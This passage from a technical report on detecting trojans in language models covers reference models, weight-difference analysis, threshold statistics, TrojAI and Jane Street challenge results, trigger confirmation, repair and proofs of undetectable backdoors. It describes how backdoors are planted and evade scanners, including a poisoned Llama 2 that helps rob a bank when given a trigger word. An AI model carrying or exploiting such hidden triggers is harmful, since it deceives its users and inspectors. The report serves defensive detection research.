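Pretraining each example model separately isn't feasible at this scale, which rules out a direct test for trojans planted during pretraining. An approximation that needs less compute would start from a checkpoint saved near the end of pretraining and train each model from there on the last 1% of the tokens. By the same formula, this would take about 580 GPU-hours per 7B model. However, the resulting models would all come from the same checkpoint, so a classifier trained on them might fail on a suspect model that was pretrained separately.

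### Using other models in place of labelled ones

Training a detector on small models and applying it to large ones would save the most, but the evidence that this works is poor. PEFTGuard's classifiers can't accept matrices of a different size, and the statistic that worked on Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter adapters failed at 7 billion. The uneven results in ToxScreen suggest that the same poisoned data may produce different trojans in different base models. Small models are still useful for developing a method if the inspector recalibrates it on a few models of the size to be inspected.

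TrojAI tried this kind of recalibration. In some later rounds, NIST released only one clean and one trojaned example. For llm-pretrain-apr2024, Reese and colleagues list 12 training models, but NIST's page for the round lists two, both trojaned, perhaps because the page describes an earlier revision. NIST refers teams who want clean examples to Hugging Face.

Public models are plentiful and varied, and most are probably clean. If 1% of a thousand downloaded fine-tunes contained trojans, labelling them all clean would mislabel only ten. The greater danger is that the inspector would have trained all the trojaned examples and other people all the clean ones. A classifier could then score well by detecting differences in training settings, such as the learning rate, instead of trojans. Public models are therefore safer for testing a detector's false alarms than as the clean half of its training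 set.

One-class anomaly detection needs no trojaned examples. The inspector measures many clean models and flags any suspect that falls outside their range. Outlier detection has worked on image classifiers. The final-layer test in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) looks for an outlier among the classes of a single model. It detected 98% of the trojaned networks in a set of more than 650 models, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of the clean ones. A language model has no small set of classes to compare in this way, so the inspector has to compare it with other models.

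Whether that works depends on how much clean models vary. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning shifted the best statistic by 4.2 standard deviations on the smaller base model and 0.26 on the larger. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of clean adapters would catch over 99% of trojaned ones on the smaller model and about 8% on the larger. Combining many statistics might work better, but the inspector would have to choose them without knowing which ones respond to trojans.

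### Students distilled from the suspect

The inspector can also make reference models from the suspect. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one on ordinary text. If the text doesn't contain the trigger, the student should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without the trojan. Reese and colleagues report that one of TrojAI's most successful methods for inspectors with few examples trained several students this way. It then used a statistical test to compare the students' L1 norms, the sums of the absolute values of the weights, with the suspect's, which differed from the students' if the suspect was trojaned.

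They don't report how well this worked on large language models. The students may also inherit the trojan. In an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications, Reese called distillation into a smaller model a "pretty reliable" way to remove "some of the triggers". That is encouraging for repairing a model, but a student that keeps the trojan would make the suspect model look normal.

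The compute needed to train the students depends on their starting weights. A 7B student that starts from a public model and trains on 10 million tokens would take about 0.4 GPU-hours, including the time to run the suspect, so 20 students would take about 8 GPU-hours. A student that starts from random weights would need closer to full pretraining. Starting from a public model makes the method similar to Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching, which trains one such reference model per suspect. Both methods have to be repeated for every suspect, whereas a labelled population can be built once and used for thousands of suspects.

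### The base as the only reference

Subtracting the base model's weights requires no other example models, and it has the best record of these substitutes for large models. Petrowitsch and colleagues read planted behaviours from the weight difference of a 4-billion-parameter model. A public challenge has since provided a test at a much larger scale. The trading firm Jane Street planted trojans in three copies of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and in a smaller practice model based on Qwen2.5 7B. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a participant's attempt to find them.

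In the practice model, only the feed-forward matrices differed from the base model, and one singular value dominated the difference. The participant multiplied the difference by increasing factors, added it back to the base and ran the result. At a factor of about 5, the model began to recite the planted output, the digits of the golden ratio, without the trigger. At 10 it wrote gibberish. Further prompts showed that asking for digits of pi triggered the trojan as intended, but some requests about other constants did too.

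Running amplified copies of the large models would have cost too much, so the participant worked from their weights. Only three kinds of attention matrix had changed. Translating the strongest directions into tokens gave mostly noise, but in one model, layers 3 to 5 all favoured tokens containing "O" or ".O". From these lists, Google's Gemini model suggested that the altered model simulates the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, when given a bare grid of such characters. A few prompts confirmed this. The other two models remained unsolved.

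This approach also requires the right base model. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the original model is often unavailable when a model comes from a public repository. Even good documentation can be ambiguous. For llm-pretrain-apr2024, NIST's page links to the raw version of Llama 2 7B, while the team that won the round names the chat version as the starting point.

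An inspector also can't tell how unusual a difference is from the base model alone. The Jane Street participant knew that every model contained a trojan and could keep looking until something made sense. An inspector who doesn't know whether a model contains a trojan would need clean fine-tunes of the same base to judge whether a list of tokens full of "O" was suspicious. A few dozen might be enough, and the inspector would not need trojaned models as well.

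## Turning a score into a decision

After getting a detector's score, an inspector still has to decide whether to accept the model, reject it or look further. The right choice depends on the score, how common trojans are and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Setting the threshold

An inspector can score n clean fine-tunes of the same base model and set the threshold at the highest score. If the next model is clean and comes from the same source, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above the threshold, which is 1.2% for 80 models. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires about 1,000 clean models.

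An inspector who also has trojaned examples can set the threshold between the clean and trojaned scores. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold for their adapter scanner a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest trojaned one. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. If the groups overlap, their rule picks the threshold that maximises the share of trojaned adapters caught minus the share of clean ones flagged. This rule treats a one-point rise in the percentage of trojans missed as equal to a one-point rise in the percentage of clean adapters flagged. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, 100 of them trojaned, the first is one adapter and the second is 999.

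A detector's probability also has to be corrected for how rare trojans are. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of clean and trojaned models gives a model a score of 0.9, and 90% of the models with that score in a similarly balanced set are trojaned. The odds of a trojan in such a set are then 9 to 1. If only one incoming model in 1,000 has a trojan, the inspector has to multiply these odds by 1/999, which gives 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. About half of TrojAI's models were trojaned, so its detectors' scores would need the same kind of correction on a public hub.

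A 0.9% probability of a trojan may still justify a further check. If the check costs $1,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.1%. Rejecting a useful model usually costs more than checking it, so rejection requires a higher probability.

### What a small test supports

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that a test without false alarms leaves plausible:

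p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The last two columns of the table apply that rate to the hub, where 100 of the 100,000 adapters are trojaned, assuming the scanner catches all 100.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms on the hub | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 39,300 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 | 9% |
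| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

The second row applies to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' perfect score. The formula treats the tested adapters as a random sample of those on the hub, which they were not.

TrojAI's first round on large language models had only 12 test models, six clean and six trojaned, according to NIST's page for the round. Random scores would rank all six trojaned models above all six clean ones once in 924 tries on average. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a single perfect entry, but among 100 entries with random scores, the chance of at least one perfect ranking would be about 10%. Four teams had perfect scores, which makes luck a very unlikely explanation.

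A perfect ranking of 12 models gives little information about error rates. A detector that catches only 61% of trojaned models has a 5% chance of catching six out of six, so the true detection rate could plausibly be that low. NIST has also put the 12 models online, in a record first issued in August 2025, so developers of later detectors may have seen them before testing.

### Checks on a published result

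A large test can also mislead if its models are near copies of the training models. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test, for example, every trigger had also appeared in training, so the sample size for new triggers was zero. A convincing test keeps whole groups of models out of training:

| Kept out of training | What the detector might otherwise have learned |
|---|---|
| Triggers | The traces of one word, such as "cf" |
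| Planted behaviours | The traces of one response, such as "HACKED" |
| Tasks | Which tasks the trojaned models performed |
| Seeds | Particular starting weights or data orders |
| Base versions | Quirks of one release of the base model |

Training settings belong on this list too. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors that did well on standard benchmarks often missed trojans planted with training settings outside the usual range. They suggest varying these settings in the reference population.

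The test set should include clean models trained with the same recipe as the trojaned ones, plus some trained with other recipes to test for false alarms. Khilar found that a difference in recipe made a weight-based detector flag two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight difference to the same typical size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every trojan. The correction is promising but needs a larger test, because by the formula above, zero out of six is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

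A researcher can check for a badly built collection of models by training a simple baseline classifier on the training settings alone, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the number of examples. Its ROC-AUC should be close to 0.5. If it reaches 0.9, a weight classifier could score 0.9 on the same models just by inferring their training settings from the weights.

Researchers should also fix the method before they build the test. Khilar wrote down the rule for a method that looks for trigger words in the weights, then created new triggers on two small language models. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changes act on each token and compares the result with the same measurement on at least five clean fine-tunes. This comparison is essential because the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The top-ranked token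 was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary trojans, which supports a true rate of at least 81% for trojans of this kind.

### Overfitting and ensembles in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors were narrowly specialised by running those from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later entries transferred better. There was no such comparison for text models.

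They also checked the last of those image rounds for overfitting. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. Scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had learned the test set's contents through repeated submissions.

A high score can still come partly from luck when many entries compete on one test set. The table below shows results for the single entry that scored best on each text round's test set and for two ensembles, which combine the scores of several entries. One ensemble is a linear combination that drops less useful entries, and the other is a support vector machine, a more flexible method. Each cell gives cross-entropy (lower is better) on the test set and then on the holdout set.

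| Round | Leading single entry | Linear ensemble | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.252 / 0.241 | 0.161 / 0.152 | 0.087 / 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.255 / 0.296 | 0.166 / 0.343 | 0.240 / 0.337 |
| 7 | 0.297 / 0.322 | 0.226 / 0.221 | 0.180 / 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.307 / 0.436 | 0.253 / 0.483 | 0.334 / 0.701 |
| 9 | 0.326 / 0.391 | 0.330 / 0.487 | 0.304 / 0.605 |

In Round 8, the leading entry's cross-entropy rose by 42% on the holdout models. The ensembles beat the leading entry on the holdout set in Rounds 5 and 7 but did worse in the other three rounds. Combining detectors, which had helped in the text-classifier rounds, therefore did not always help on new models.

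Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they always make the same mistakes. In the text rounds, the average correlation between two entries' scores was between 0.68 and 0.86.

Another analysis of Round 6 used a random forest to combine the same seven entries. Its cross-entropy on the holdout set was 0.203, compared with 0.280 and 0.329 for forests that used only one team's entries. A forest with four entries, two from each team, scored 0.218 but was more dependable. Over 1,000 repetitions on random subsets of the models, its worst result was 0.327, compared with 0.499 for the forest with all seven. An inspector who wants an ensemble should therefore prefer a few detectors that work in different ways, and needs fresh labelled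 models to check the combination.

### Natural trojans

Some false alarms point to natural trojans, which are real weaknesses that clean models develop by learning false shortcuts. For example, if nearly every review that mentions a certain actor is positive, a sentiment model may learn to treat the name as praise. Someone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it even though nobody planted it.

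Reese and colleagues looked for possible natural trojans among the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged, using each team's best entry. In the five text rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models, with the highest share in Round 5 (36 of 252). Half of those 36 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in the round. The reviews may have taught the models shortcuts, or the detectors may have handled that dataset badly. The analysis did not establish that the models had natural trojans.

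*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for such flaws in 14 public language-processing models. The search found a trigger of at most ten words in every model, with an ASR above 80%. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion to look for natural trojans in models of computer code. A working trigger therefore does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

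Reese and colleagues also devote a section to natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments use planted ones. They used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trojaned through poisoned human feedback, with "CalatheaOrnata" as the trigger. The model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the request ended with the trigger. When the researchers averaged the attention each word received across 32 layers of 32 heads, the trigger received a large share. Simpler patterns hardly varied by layer, with about 5.5% of attention going from a token to itself and 4% to the token before it.

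This is weak evidence even for planted trojans. The tokenizer split the trigger into seven tokens, and the researchers added up the attention to all seven, so a long trigger would stand out even without a trojan. They also did not run a clean Llama 2 on the same prompt, though their Gemma 2 attention comparison, described earlier, did include a clean model. But a natural trojan might well draw as much attention to its trigger as a planted one, because a model can attend strongly to a word regardless of why it learned to depend on it.

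A better way to tell natural trojans from planted ones is to train a clean model on similar data, if the inspector can get any, because a natural trojan will often appear in that model too. How often a trigger works is another clue. In TrojAI's image models, planted triggers nearly always worked, but once the analysts had set aside patches that matched a planted trigger, no remaining patch of the same size and position worked more than 80% of the time. The results for the 14 language-processing models suggest that 80% would be a poor dividing line for text.

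### After a flag

The inspector should first quarantine the model and record its source and a hash of the file, so that nobody uses or replaces it during the investigation. A weight score alone shows only that the weights resemble those of known trojaned models, which can happen when someone trained on poisoned data without producing a working trojan. Even a correct flag may point to the wrong weights. After Khilar restored the base values of all the weights that the method had read, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

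Confirming a trojan requires running the model in isolation. If a fixed output seems likely, the inspector can look for it with a target inversion method such as BAIT. Otherwise, the inspector can search for a trigger, preferably starting from clues in the weights. For example, Khilar's method returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which leaves only the surrounding words to find.

Checking a candidate trigger is much easier than finding one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a test that ranks possible triggers by how far they disturb a model's attention compared with its base model. The test ranked the true trigger first of 192 candidates in every trojaned model, but searches that started from random tokens never found it. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a search must also exclude tokens with a natural link to the suspected output, such as "great"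 when the output is a positive label.

The inspector then has to retest the best candidates on new prompts. If a harmless token has a 5% chance of changing each answer, about eight of 24,000 such tokens tested on 20 prompts would change six or more answers by chance. Most of those eight would fail a second test.

The new prompts should also be run on the base model and on clean fine-tunes of it. If the candidate changes only the suspect's behaviour, the suspect's own fine-tuning is probably the cause. If the candidate has the same effect on the base, it may be a jailbreak, or the base itself may have a trojan. If the effect appears in a clean fine-tune for the same task but not in the base, that suggests a natural trojan.

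A second test can make a weak scanner useful. In the hub example, 5,800 false alarms and 100 correct flags go on to the second test. If it catches 95% of the trojaned adapters and wrongly confirms 1% of the clean ones, 95 correct flags and 58 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but natural trojans may cause false alarms in both.

Failing to find a trigger does not show that the model is clean. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that trigger inversion for images becomes ineffective when the inspector doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. One common method flags an image model if an exceptionally small patch makes it assign images to one class, so it can miss triggers that are not patches. A text search for short phrases could likewise miss a trigger based on style or topic. If the weight score remains high and unexplained, the inspector should keep the model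 in quarantine or reject it.

The safest replacement is a trusted base model, newly fine-tuned on data that the user controls. Repairing the suspect model is riskier because, according to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a trojan is an unsolved problem. One repair method, SEAM, trains a classifier on randomly labelled clean data until it loses both the trojan and the ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

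TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which is the fraction of the attack success rate (ASR) that the repair removes multiplied by the fraction of accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts the ASR from 98% to 5% while accuracy falls from 92% to 90% has a fidelity of 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, so an inspector who never found it cannot calculate fidelity and will not know whether the repair worked.

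### What a clean score leaves open

A clean score lowers the probability of a trojan, sometimes only slightly. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 61% of them with no false alarms. A clean score then lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500. The detection rate may be much lower for an unfamiliar trigger, or for a trojan in weights that the detector does not read. An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to pass it.

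*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some trojans are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature check to the model and activates the trojan by hiding a valid signature in small changes to the input. An inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's, but this guarantee does not extend to an inspector who can read the weights.

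Their stronger result covers detection from the weights, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. Training for both starts from random numbers. The attacker follows the training procedure and uses the real data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. No efficient algorithm can then tell the trojaned model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The proof for the first kind of model assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes that sparse principal component analysis is.

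*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee that holds however much computing power the inspector has. It also discusses earlier work that extends undetectable trojans to language models, but only if the clean models also contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models lack.

None of these proofs covers a transformer fine-tuned on poisoned examples. Khilar points out that they assume an attacker who constructs the weights, and cites an argument that a trojan planted through training should be easier to recover, because training had to be able to learn it. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a model is clean, but they do not show that the trojans in TrojAI or on adapter hubs are undetectable.

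Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process instead of inspecting only its result. The customer could supply the random numbers, and the supplier could prove that it ran the agreed program. This suits a customer who is buying only computing power. Verification is much harder when the supplier also chooses the data and training method, as the publisher of a downloaded model usually has.
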